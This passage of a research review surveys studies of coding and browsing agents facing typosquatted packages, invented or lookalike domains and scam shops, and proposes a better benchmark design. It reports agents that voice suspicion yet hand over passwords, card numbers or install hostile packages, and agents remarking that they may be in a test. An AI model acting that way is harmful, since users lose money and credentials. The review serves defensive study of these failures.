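Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's better result to its pause for approval before each command, and Copilot CLI's better result to the security advice in its standing instructions. The swap shows that the program matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of either feature. The runs were also non-interactive, so no user could approve a command.

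Whether the agents followed an instruction depended on where it came from. When a program's error message suggested installing an extra package, all nine combinations refused in every run. They were much more willing to follow setup files. In a test of dependency confusion, a private registry offered a fake version of a public testing tool with an implausibly high version number. Every combination using Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided it in all ten of its runs. The three Codex models and Cursor avoided it in only five of their 40 runs.

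Agents often knew enough to spot a bad package but didn't use that knowledge until someone asked. In a follow-up test in Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 installed the package from the local registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, it identified the problem every time. The model seems not to have considered whether the package was safe before installing it. The transcripts don't show any earlier suspicion, so this isn't quite a detection-action gap.

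Security instructions helped only with the danger they described. Codex models caught a hidden reference to an untrusted registry in 93% of runs when told to look for untrusted sources, but never caught it without security instructions. The same instructions did nothing to stop them from installing versions with known security flaws. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test these instructions on misspelt names.

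### The missing experiment

Few controlled experiments have tested how coding agents handle lookalike packages. *YUL* (2026), a paper about outdated dependencies, reviews attacks on coding agents and cites Bagmar and Saraf's experiment for misspelt names and two other studies for malicious skills. In the llms.txt experiment that Schneier described, agents on real networks installed freshly registered packages, but the experiment couldn't count refusals. None of these studies gives agents a typosquat that installs and works, then counts how many inspect it, warn about it or install it.

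Researchers could run that test safely on a private copy of PyPI, where no outsider could install the packages. Every agent would get the same programming task, and only the package would change.

| Package offered | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| The real package under its correct name | Whether the agent can do the task |
| A genuine package published last week | False alarms about new software |
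| A misspelt name that nobody has registered | Whether an error leads to a correction |
| The same misspelt name, registered yesterday | Whether the agent notices without an error |
| The same misspelt name, with a long release history | Whether suspicion depends on the package's age |

The lookalikes would have to work as well as the real package, because otherwise a crash could reveal them. The researchers should also vary whether the name comes from the user, a document or the model's memory, since Opus 4.8's different responses suggest that the source matters.

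For each run, researchers would record whether the agent looked up the name, read the package's code, warned the user or asked a question, and whether it did so before or after the install. Developers given the same tasks would provide a human baseline, which Bagmar and Saraf's study lacks.

The test would need more runs than the existing studies used. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% and a 10% install rate takes about 435 independent runs per condition. Ten runs on each of 40 names wouldn't count as 400 independent runs, because an agent that recognises a name once will probably recognise it again. Several hundred different names with one or two runs each would be better.

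## Measurements of invented and lookalike web addresses

A browsing agent can end up on a fake site by supplying the wrong address itself, for example when a user asks it to log in to a bank without giving the bank's domain. It can also accept a deceptive address from somebody else, such as a misspelt link in an email. A model that can supply the bank's real domain may still overlook a misspelt copy of it, so recalling addresses and spotting lookalikes need separate tests.

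### Addresses from memory

In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the sites of 50 brands in fields such as finance, retail and utilities. It used ordinary questions, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 hostnames (full site names, such as login.example.com) on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, five (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 (29%) were unregistered, inactive or parked (owned but showing only a placeholder page).

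Netcraft wrote that the model gave the correct address two-thirds of the time, and ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) passed on a similar figure that July. But the published breakdown counts each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gives a bank's real domain nine times and an invented one once, half of the distinct domains are wrong, but only a tenth of the answers are. Netcraft's test therefore shows that these models invented login addresses, especially for regional banks and credit unions, but not how often.

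*ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) asked five open models twice for the official domain of each of 64 brands, mostly technology companies. Each model gave the same answers both times and was right for between 54 and 61 brands. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, got 54 right and declined to answer for the other ten, so it never named a wrong domain. Even fairly small models therefore usually give the correct main address for famous brands.

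Language models do worse when a task demands more addresses than they know. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) told four Gemini and Claude models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands that phishing sites often imitate. The average share of listed domains that belonged to the brand ranged from 54% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). For Fastly, a network company with few public domains, the share was only about a third. The fixed number probably caused many of these errors, since a model asked about a brand with 20 domains has to make up the other 30.

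Web search helped one of the four models slightly and made the others worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 74% to 5% because the search tool kept timing out and the model invented plausible domains instead. Search can also return a fake site that is live. In an example from Netcraft, Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models, was asked about logging in to the bank Wells Fargo and answered with an imitation site hosted on Google Sites, listing the real site further down.

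### Phantom squatting

Phantom squatting, the website counterpart of slopsquatting, is registering a web domain that language models tend to invent. The name comes from *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 publication by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. IBM's *Spooky action* uses an older term, "phantom domain", for unregistered domains that web pages link to, and cites a count of more than 572,000 of them.

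Unit 42 wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and gave them to two small, cheap models from 2025 at three temperature settings. The models produced about 2.1 million different web addresses. Threat-intelligence systems already listed 13,229 of these (0.61%) as malicious, and 809,455 (37%) did not work.

The 37% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke mistakes. Many asked for things that may not exist, such as the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace. Most of the dead addresses would also be useless to an attacker because, by Unit 42's breakdown, 89.2% were invented pages or subdomains on domains that already had an owner. The other 10.8%, about 87,630 addresses, had unregistered domains and made up about 4% of all the addresses the models produced.

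Unit 42's headline figure of roughly 250,000 unregistered domains conflicts with its breakdown, which covers 87,630 addresses and so can't include more than 87,630 domains. Unit 42 also says it identified dead addresses by looking up their hostnames, yet it classes half of them as invented pages on real domains. A hostname lookup doesn't check whether a page exists, so a missing page wouldn't make it fail. The number of domains open to attackers is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three.

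The registration dates are more informative. Unit 42 kept a watchlist of the unregistered domains and monitored new registrations:

| Imitated brand | Time from the model's answer to the registration |
|---|---|
| National postal service (malicious Android app) | 51 days |
| Sports betting company | 45 days |
| Second sports betting company | 40 days |
| European regional bank | 35 days |
| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days |
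| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | registered 11 months before the answer |

In the first five cases, models produced the name before the registration that Unit 42 detected. In the European bank case, this was a re-registration, so the domain had a previous owner. The marketplace domain appeared 13 times, from both models and at every temperature setting.

Unit 42 argues that a model's prediction led the marketplace attacker to the spoofed domain, "via the same mechanism". Its evidence is a project folder from an AI coding assistant, found among the attacker's files. The folder shows that a model helped build the fake site, but not that it suggested the domain. Most of the names in these cases add a word such as "login", "business" or "app" to a brand, a practice called combosquatting that fraudsters used long before language models. The attacker in the Emirates came up with the bank's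 name independently of Unit 42's pipeline.

A comparison group would help, as it did in Churilov's study of package names. Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains on its watchlist people registered in total, or how many they registered from a similar set of plausible names that no model had produced. The watchlist has at least tens of thousands of brand-like names, so people would register some of them by chance. Unit 42 also hasn't shown that a model sent a victim to any of these sites. Its study does establish that defenders can use models to predict some of the domains that attackers will register, which is useful even if the attackers didn't get the names from a model.

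### Detection rates and false alarms

In recognition tests, a model judges whether a given address is genuine. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested three models on 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate addresses from a public dataset. The models received only the text of each address, first without examples and then with six labelled ones.

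| Model | Phishing detected, no examples | False alarms, no examples | Phishing detected, six examples | False alarms, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.7% | 88.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.8% | 12.7% | 89.7% | 4.7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 81.0% | 2.6% | 95.0% | 6.9% |

These percentages follow from the paper's error counts and recall figures. The paper uses "recall" to mean the share of legitimate addresses that a model recognised, which readers could easily mistake for a detection rate.

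An agent meets far fewer phishing addresses than this test contained. If a share $p$ of addresses are phishing, and the model has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

With $p=1\%$ and GPT-4o's rates without examples, only about 10% of flagged addresses are phishing. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found much the same in a sample of 1,000 addresses, ten of them phishing. Their figures imply that eight of the ten were caught and 81 legitimate addresses were flagged. An agent that stopped at every alarm would soon annoy its user, but learning to ignore the alarms would leave it unprotected.

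Models do better when they are also given the page. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, supplied the address, the page's code and a screenshot for 19,131 phishing sites and 243 genuine ones. GPT-4.1 detected 93.9% of the phishing sites, classified 1% as genuine and gave uncertain results for the rest. It flagged 2.9% of the genuine sites and gave uncertain results for another 22%, so how an agent handles uncertain results matters a great deal. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 90.5% of the phishing sites and flagged 6.2% of the genuine ones.

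### Results by type of deception

Unlike those two studies, *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Kong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates typosquats from other phishing addresses, though on a small scale. In the experiment, a compromised travel assistant recommended a link, and a second agent judged its risk. The table shows how often the second agent accepted the link in ten runs, with GPT-4o-mini running in three different agent programs without added defences.

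| Type of address | CAMEL | AutoGen | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquat with an added letter | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Typosquat with a changed letter | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Homograph with one Cyrillic letter | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Subdomain that claims to be official | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Subdomain that copies a brand's whole domain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results were consistent only for the last type, where a familiar domain appears at the front of an address that ends in the attacker's. Even these results depended on the prompt, and some combinations accepted that address every time when the researchers added defensive instructions borrowed from other work. No type is reliably the hardest, and ten runs is a small sample. Kong and colleagues also write that the MetaGPT set-up rejected added-letter typosquats, but their figures show 100% acceptance. Since they included no false-alarm test, a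 low number in the table could just mean that an agent program rejects most links.

Chiba and colleagues ran a far larger test. For each of 64 brands, they made an address that was both a typosquat and a combosquat by adding "developer-test" to a misspelt brand name. They varied the prompt in 18 ways, for instance by including or leaving out the brand's official domain. Llama 3.3 70B flagged from 13% to 100% of these addresses, depending on the prompt, while Gemma 3 27B flagged at least 77% with every prompt. When the address was given as ordinary text, neither model flagged any official domain, but Gemma 3 4B wrongly flagged 16% to 78% of them.

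The study mainly tested whether the wording of a name can make a model less suspicious. With the official domain in the prompt, Llama flagged 90.2% of addresses that contained a harmless phrase such as "not-archived", but only 44.8% when a phrase of the same length denied a danger, as "not-phishing" does. Without the official domain for comparison, words of approval such as "official" had the opposite effect, raising the share of addresses Llama flagged from 32.3% to 98.0%. Kong and colleagues saw a similar effect when removing the word "secure" from a recommendation raised acceptance from 0% to 100%.

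All of Chiba and colleagues' fake addresses were outside the official domain, which the prompt often included, so a simple string comparison with that domain would have caught every one. The model's judgement is useful only when there is no stored address to compare against, and it was least stable in those cases.

People often miss lookalike domains, so matching human performance is a low bar. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), participants who could only hover over a link in an email fell for five typosquats of well-known brands 65% to 91% of the time. In a group with a typing task, the rates were 10% to 25%. Making a model spell out a domain letter by letter might help it in the same way, but none of these studies tried it.

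### Genuine domains that look fake

Companies own many domains that look like an attacker's. They register misspellings of their own names to keep them from attackers, and they open new sites for products and regions. When Mashood and Nabeel asked models whether a domain belonged to a particular brand, models working from memory wrongly answered "no" for 74–92% of the domains the brand owned. The models rarely accepted an impostor's domain, mainly because they answered "no" for almost every domain.

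The models did much better when they could consult WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain. With it, they wrongly denied 20–33% of the brands' own domains and still accepted almost no impostors. However, the test favoured WHOIS, because Mashood and Nabeel had used WHOIS records to decide which domains belonged to each brand. The models therefore often saw the same evidence that had determined the right answer. Many of the domains were also defensive registrations that an agent would seldom need to visit.

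A model trained to spot typosquats can still mistake a real address for a fake one. In *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (Welch, 2025), a trained model reached 98% accuracy on just over 400 domains. Its errors included flagging duke-energy.com, the real address of an American power company, apparently because of the hyphen.

### Tokens, Punycode and screenshots

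Several features of how language models process text could explain these results, but researchers have tested few of them on addresses. A model receives text as tokens, chunks that may hold a whole common word or only a letter or two. A familiar brand name may be a single token, while a misspelling of it breaks into several unusual ones. Those unusual tokens could make the misspelling easier to spot, but the model could also miss it, because it never receives the letters one at a time and may just recognise the intended word.

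Replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic lookalike also changes how a model splits an address into tokens. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) cites evidence that models can respond very differently when the same prompt is split into tokens differently, and argues that lookalike characters could have this effect, but it didn't test addresses. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular models often recognise a lookalike character and read it as the original, though they fail on some characters. Silently restoring the original is correct in the exam questions that paper used, but in a web address it would lead a model to mistake an attacker's domain for the real one.

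A model could plausibly notice a homograph more easily in its encoded form, with the "xn--" prefix, than in its readable form, but none of these studies compared the two. An agent can't count on getting the encoded form, because many email programs display the readable letters, according to *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026).

Chiba and colleagues tested splitting an address into labelled parts so that the model can see which part is the subdomain. For Llama, this eliminated the effect of a reassuring subdomain. For Gemma 3 12B, it more than doubled the effect of a reassuring phrase in the domain itself, from 24 to 52 percentage points. A developer would therefore have to test the change on the particular model.

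Ji and Kim tested models on a different task, identifying the brand a phishing site was imitating. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right about 94% of the time from a screenshot and about 29% from the address alone. Many phishing addresses don't mention the brand, so the address often gives models nothing to recognise. Adding the address to the screenshot barely changed these two models' accuracy but lowered Llama's from 88% to 60%.

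When a model sees a perfect copy of a bank's page, it should name the bank and then notice that the address belongs to someone else. If it skips the second step, the screenshot makes the fake more convincing. Ji and Kim found that when GPT-4.1 called a phishing site genuine, its explanation cited signs of trustworthiness in 63 of 100 cases.

### Different clues for domains and packages

Domain names and package names both go to whoever registers them first, and a domain's owner controls its subdomains just as the owner of an npm prefix controls the packages under it. Unlike a package name, a domain lapses if its owner stops renewing it, so an address may have been correct when a model learned it, but someone else may have registered it since.

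The packages in earlier sections have no close equivalent to a site's certificate, which people easily misread. The imitation of Apple's site had a valid certificate because the issuer of an ordinary certificate checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file on the site. An attacker who has registered a misspelling of a bank's domain passes that check. An attacker can even get a certificate that contains a brand's name by requesting one for a subdomain that begins with it, a trick that Mashood and Nabeel mention.

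Certificates are more useful to people looking for fake sites, because issuers record them in public logs. *PhishReplicant* (2023) searched those logs and other records of new domains for names that resembled known phishing domains. In four weeks it identified 3,498 domains that attackers had acquired, and 2,821 of them (81%) hosted phishing within a month.

Like a package's release history, a domain's age can justify suspicion but not trust. Very new domains are suspect because Unit 42 saw malicious sites go live within hours of registration. But the fake site of the Emirati bank had been collecting passwords for nearly a year, and the domain in the Wells Fargo case belonged to Google. Mashood and Nabeel also cite a finding that almost 60% of abusive combosquatting domains last more than 1,000 days.

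Browser blocklists catch known phishing sites but not ones that nobody has reported yet. They also leave the site running, so an agent whose browser doesn't use the list can still reach it. By contrast, when PyPI or npm removes a malicious package, nobody can install it from there any more.

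## Tests of browsing agents on fraudulent sites

A browsing agent usually encounters a suspicious address partway through a task, such as buying a watch or sorting an inbox. Researchers therefore test agents on whole tasks as well as on isolated addresses, and record what happens to the user's money or password. Some also check whether the agent noticed anything wrong.

### A fake shop and a bank email

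An early demonstration was *Scamlexity*, from August 2025, by Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams. Guardio's researchers tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent.

Guardio had an AI tool build a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put a watch in the basket, filled in the saved address and card details, and placed the order without asking. In others it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't give the number of runs or how many ended each way.

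In the second test, the researchers posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, and helped the user fill in the login form, so the user never had a reason to look at the sender or the domain.

When iTnews reported Guardio's results in *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, its journalists also tried some purchases. Comet filled the basket but would not check out. This doesn't contradict Guardio's results. If an agent completes a bad purchase one time in ten, the probability that it completes none in five attempts is $0.9^5$, or 59%. A few runs can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show that it is common or that it has gone away.

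Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Comet, flagged neither site. Such misses are common. *ReDence* (2026) tested four browser protection tools on about 4,000 scam websites and found that the tools initially covered between 15.2% and 20.1% of the sites. An agent that relies on the browser's warnings will get no warning on most scam sites.

Perplexity had not responded publicly when CyberInsider covered the findings. It later let users require Comet to ask permission before logging in or buying something, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. That setting would have interrupted the watch purchase, but the user would still have had to spot the fake domain, and people often miss those. Perplexity also built a filter called BrowseSafe, which The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* describes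 as targeting malicious instructions hidden in web pages. An ordinary fake shop doesn't need hidden instructions to work.

In 2026 Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* showed that an attacker who can observe an agent's reactions can use them to improve a fraudulent page. Comet rejected the first three versions and accepted the fourth, all in under four minutes. Tests with fixed pages may therefore overstate an agent's safety against a persistent attacker.

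### Workplace tasks with hidden traps

Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a more systematic test, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), from the password manager company 1Password. In each of its 30 scenarios, a simulated user asks the model to do ordinary office work with simulated email, web browsing and a password vault. Nobody tells the model to look for threats. The traps include phishing links and a contractor's email domain that differs from the real one by one character.

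Eight models ran every scenario three times. Their average safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. 1Password also counted critical failures, meaning actions that would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system. There were 287 across all models and runs, and every model had some in every run. (The article's introduction gives a count of 65 for six models and doesn't explain the difference.)

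The critical failures are easier to interpret than the scores, because a model that warns the user and then does the dangerous thing scores higher than one that never notices the danger. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document, fetched the user's real password and submitted it on a lookalike Microsoft login page. It correctly pointed out that the domain wasn't the company's, but only after the attacker had the password.

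1Password then gave the models a security skill of about 1,200 words that doesn't mention any of the scenarios. One of its rules is to read a domain from the right-hand end, where the owner's part is, before opening the link. Critical failures fell from 287 to 10, and all eight models scored between 94.7% and 99.3%. On the shared-document scenario, the average score rose from 13% to 100%.

This is a large effect, but the same company wrote the test and the advice, and the advice covers the kinds of trap in the test. Meller also reports no results for legitimate emails and links, so a model that treated everything as suspicious could have earned the same scores. SCAM also tests more than lookalike names. In the one scenario that every model failed without the skill, the model forwarded a colleague's meeting notes with passwords still in them.

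### Agents that voice suspicion and submit anyway

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test called Scammer4U. The researchers built 91 fraudulent websites and ten benign ones, and gave agents a made-up user's personal details, including critical data such as a US social security number, a payment card and a password. Four models visited the sites under four sets of instructions, with five runs of each combination. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which critical data reached the attacker.

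| Added instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.0 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| One-line privacy reminder | 36.4 | 47.7 | 83.8 | 81.8 | 62.4 |
| Phishing checklist | 19.1 | 38.9 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| Stop and reflect before submitting | 24.0 | 36.1 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 49.4 |

The instructions helped three of the models considerably and Llama 4 Scout hardly at all. Before the experiment, Roy and colleagues had committed to calling such instructions sufficient if any of them cut the overall rate by 30 percentage points, but the best one cut it by 23.3.

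A separate language model read the agents' reasoning and judged whether they had called the site suspicious. With the instruction to reflect, agents that had done so still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions. Roy and colleagues give a rate of 66.1% for sessions without any stated suspicion. The share $f$ of sessions with suspicion follows from these figures and the overall rate:

$$35.9f + 66.1(1-f) = 49.4, \qquad f \approx 0.55$$

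In about 50 of every 100 sessions, the agent handed over the data. It was suspicious in about 20 of those sessions and not in the other 30. If suspicion had always stopped the agent, 60% of the losses would still have happened.

Roy and colleagues use the name "detection-action gap" for the 30.2-point difference between the two rates. This is confusing, because a bigger difference would be better news: it would mean that suspicious agents stopped more often. The gap in the usual sense corresponds to the 35.9%:

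$$\text{detection-action gap}=\frac{\text{cases where the agent recognised the danger and then went ahead}}{\text{all cases where it recognised the danger first}}$$

Llama 4 Scout made the remark in the paper's title only after submitting a social security number and card details. It recognised the danger too late, as Opus 4.6 did with the shared document. If the 35.9% includes many such sessions, it overstates the gap.

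The results on the ten benign sites don't show that the agents could tell good sites from bad ones. Roy and colleagues report that agents leaked nothing on these sites, and conclude that the agents don't simply fill in every form. But they define a leak as data reaching an attacker, and a benign site has no attacker, so the rate would be 0% whatever the agents did. If the 0% instead means that the agents submitted nothing, then they failed to complete legitimate forms that asked for the same details.

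### Why agents go ahead

Newer models fell for fewer scams in a November 2026 test, though on different sites. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites as local copies on which no real money moves. They made sure each site showed a warning sign before the last step. On one rental site, for instance, the user had to pay a deposit to a private person, and under the terms it would not count towards the rent.

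Each of six models attempted 377 tasks on these sites once. GPT-5.6 Luna completed the harmful action in 11% of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash in 18%, Kimi K3 in 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. Luna and Haiku both warned the user in 79% of tasks, and Luna's rate of harmful actions was lower partly because it more often failed partway through a task. On 53 legitimate sites, the models completed 94% to 100% of the tasks.

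In 220 of the 492 failures (45%), the agent had named a specific risk before it acted. Wu and colleagues also report how often agents went ahead after raising a concern, which they defined more loosely. Agents did so in 328 of the 1,433 payment tasks where they had raised a concern (23%), but in only three of the 360 involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

The evidence mostly suggests that the agents understood what they were looking at and that their remarks weren't just vague hedging. When Wu and colleagues asked the same models whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of the ones that had fooled them. They also wrongly flagged at most 9% of the legitimate sites, so they weren't just saying yes. However, the question prompts a model to look harder, so this doesn't show what the agent believed during the task.

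Of 354 agents that expressed concern and went ahead, 317 cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. But agents that stopped often cited the request too, arguing that it did not cover the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite choices. The reason a model gives for an action may not be what caused it, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that it was.

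In tests of three models, Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the request warning that some websites may be scams and asking the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Failures fell from about 25% to about 1%. The warning prevented 130 of the 132 failures in which the agent had already named a risk, so those agents were able to act on their suspicion. This fits the idea that they had taken the original request as permission to go ahead, because asking them to check withdraws that permission. But the warning also prevented 146 of the 155 failures in which the agent had named no risk, and those look more like inattention.

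Bagmar and Saraf saw something similar with packages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a bad one in every run, but identified the problem as soon as the user asked for a security review. Scammer4U's one-line reminder lowered the overall rate by only ten points, possibly because the models were older and the reminder was about privacy rather than scams. The websites could also explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues put a visible warning sign on each of theirs.

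A belief that nothing was at stake does not fully explain why the agents went ahead. Some speculated that they were in a test, most often Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did so in 70% of its runs. Leaving out every run with such a remark changed no model's failure or detection rate by more than eight percentage points, though that isn't negligible next to a rate of 26%. Wu and colleagues also told three models that the payments were real and irreversible. This turned 77 failures into detections and 61 detections into failures, so the net effect was close to zero.

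These findings make an agent's remarks a poor basis for a safeguard. In 164 of the 220 failures in which the agent named a risk, it did so only in its reasoning, so a monitor that read just its messages would have missed the concern. A monitor that read the reasoning would catch more of the failures, but it would still miss those in which the agent never became suspicious.

### Logging in at a lookalike address

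ScamWorld mainly tests whether agents notice bad terms. Hiding the web address raised the failure rate by only about two percentage points, and 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. Agents do much worse on copied login pages, where the address may be the only thing wrong.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on login pages for 15 fictional services. In the main experiment, the user gave an address and asked the agent to log in. Half of the 512 cases were fraudulent, and each had a legitimate counterpart with the same service and style of request. The researchers counted a leak only when account details reached an unauthorised address, and a false alarm whenever the agent submitted nothing to a legitimate one.

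| Model | All leaks, % | False alarms, % | Typosquat, % leaked | Homograph, % leaked | Wrong ending, % leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
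| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 68.7 | 56.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 75.0 | 43.8 | 75.0 |

Each figure for a type of deception comes from 32 cases, so one case changes it by about three points, but the models still clearly differ. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely missed a misspelt address, while GPT-5.6 Luna missed more than two in five and did no better than the older GPT-5-mini. Luna had been the most cautious model in ScamWorld, so a model that does well on scam shops may still miss lookalike addresses.

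The overall leak rates overstate the problem with misleading domain names, because one of the eight types of deception used the right domain over an unencrypted connection. Most models leaked in over 80% of those cases. Excluding those cases lowers the leak rate from 31% to 23% for Opus 4.8 and from 20% to 10% for Sonnet 5.

A wrong domain ending was hard to detect because the services were fictional, so no model could have known how a bank's real address ended unless it was told. A misspelling at least conflicts with the name of the service. In two of the four experimental conditions, the researchers either supplied the correct domain with an instruction to compare it with the site's domain, or provided a tool that did the comparison. In the other two, they did not give the model the correct domain.

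Supplying the domain reduced both leaks and false alarms. For GPT-5-mini, leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and false alarms from 25.0% to 1.6%. For Opus 4.8, leaks fell from 46.9% to 12.0% and false alarms from 18.8% to zero. Sonnet 5's leaks fell to 12.5%. One case in eight used the right domain without encryption, so the two Claude models' remaining leaks are about what we'd expect if they now caught every wrong domain and missed only the unencrypted cases.

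In another experiment, the agent had to sort an inbox that contained either one phishing email or one legitimate account notice. Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases but submitted nothing in 88.3% of legitimate ones. Ahmed and colleagues treat the second figure as a failure. That seems harsh, because the user had asked the agent to sort the inbox and hadn't mentioned logging in. Many people would prefer an agent that told them about the notice and waited.

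The same doubt applies to their recovery test, in which a phishing email referred to a real task and the agent could find the genuine address elsewhere. GPT-5-mini ignored the bad link and logged in at the right address in 27.7% of cases, the highest rate of the seven models, but it leaked in another 10.4%. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it also never recovered. It referred the matter to the user in 722 of the 768 cases, which is a sensible response to a phishing email.

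Urgency works well on people but had little effect on agents in these tests. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) lists "urgent verification" among the cues an attacker can use to steer an agent. However, Roy and colleagues compared pairs of sites that differed only in such cues and found that the cues had no clear effect. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment, six of the seven models leaked less when the user was in a hurry than when the request was neutral.

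### Designing a test of vigilance

None of these benchmarks is adequate by itself, though each has features worth copying. Coding agents need a similar test that uses package installs instead of logins.

| Benchmark | Fraudulent cases | Legitimate cases | Runs of each case | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meller's SCAM | 30 | None reported | 3 | Unsafe actions, with some credit for warnings |
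| Roy and colleagues' Scammer4U | 91 | 10 | 5 | Critical data submitted |
| Wu and colleagues' ScamWorld | 377 | 53 | 1 | Payment or other final action completed |
| Ahmed and colleagues' CredLeakBench (logins and inboxes) | 384 | 384 | 3 | Account data submitted |

Tests must not warn the agent about the traps. The models Wu and colleagues tested recognised 97% of scams when asked, but they stopped and warned the user in only 75% of tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses unannounced traps with web forms. The user asks for help with something like a tax refund, and the attack succeeds if the agent enters the user's details on the fake site. A coding agent should likewise get a programming task that happens to need a package, without being asked whether the package is safe.

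Each trap also needs a legitimate counterpart that is equally unfamiliar, or an agent can pass by rejecting everything new. A newly registered lookalike package should be paired with a genuine package that is also new. A fraudulent website could be paired with a company's new regional site, or with a real address that has an awkward hyphen.

The names should be new because models may have seen old ones in training. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* audited coding agents on a security benchmark and found that the main confirmed way of cheating was recalling answers from training. 1Password has published all of SCAM's scenarios, so later models may learn them too. Fictional services avoid this problem, but Ahmed and colleagues ran into another: nobody can recognise a wrong address for a bank that doesn't exist. Researchers could instead generate new misspellings of real names for every round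 and serve them only on a closed network.

Scores should depend on what the agent did and when. *WebTrap Park* (2026) records clicks and typing in the web page itself, so it can score different agent programs in the same way. In package tests, an agent that runs the install command for a fraudulent package should fail, even if it warns the user afterward. Asking the user before installing should be a separate category, because the agent has neither failed nor finished the task.

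Researchers also have to count finished legitimate tasks, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would be rated the safest. Wu and colleagues' one-sentence warning looks good by this standard. The three models completed all their legitimate tasks without the warning and 154 of 159 with it. Qwen3.8 Flash accounted for four of the five tasks left unfinished.

Repeated runs are necessary because, as Guardio's tests of Comet showed, an agent can refuse a site once and buy from it the next time. Even a low failure rate $p$ adds up over $n$ encounters:

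$$\text{chance of at least one failure}=1-(1-p)^n$$

With a 2% failure rate and 50 independent encounters, the chance is 64%.

### When attacks are rare

As with phishing addresses, most warnings about packages can be wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose agents install 100,000 packages, 100 of which are hostile, and a check detects 95% of the hostile packages and raises false alarms on 2% of the others. These numbers are illustrative, but the detection and false alarm rates would be good by the standards of the tests above.

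| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile packages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate packages | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

The check catches 95 of the 100 hostile packages, but only 4.5% of its 2,093 warnings are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of hostile and legitimate packages, 98% of its warnings would be correct. *TraceScope* (2026) modelled this effect for phishing detectors, and all the systems it compared got worse when phishing was very rare.

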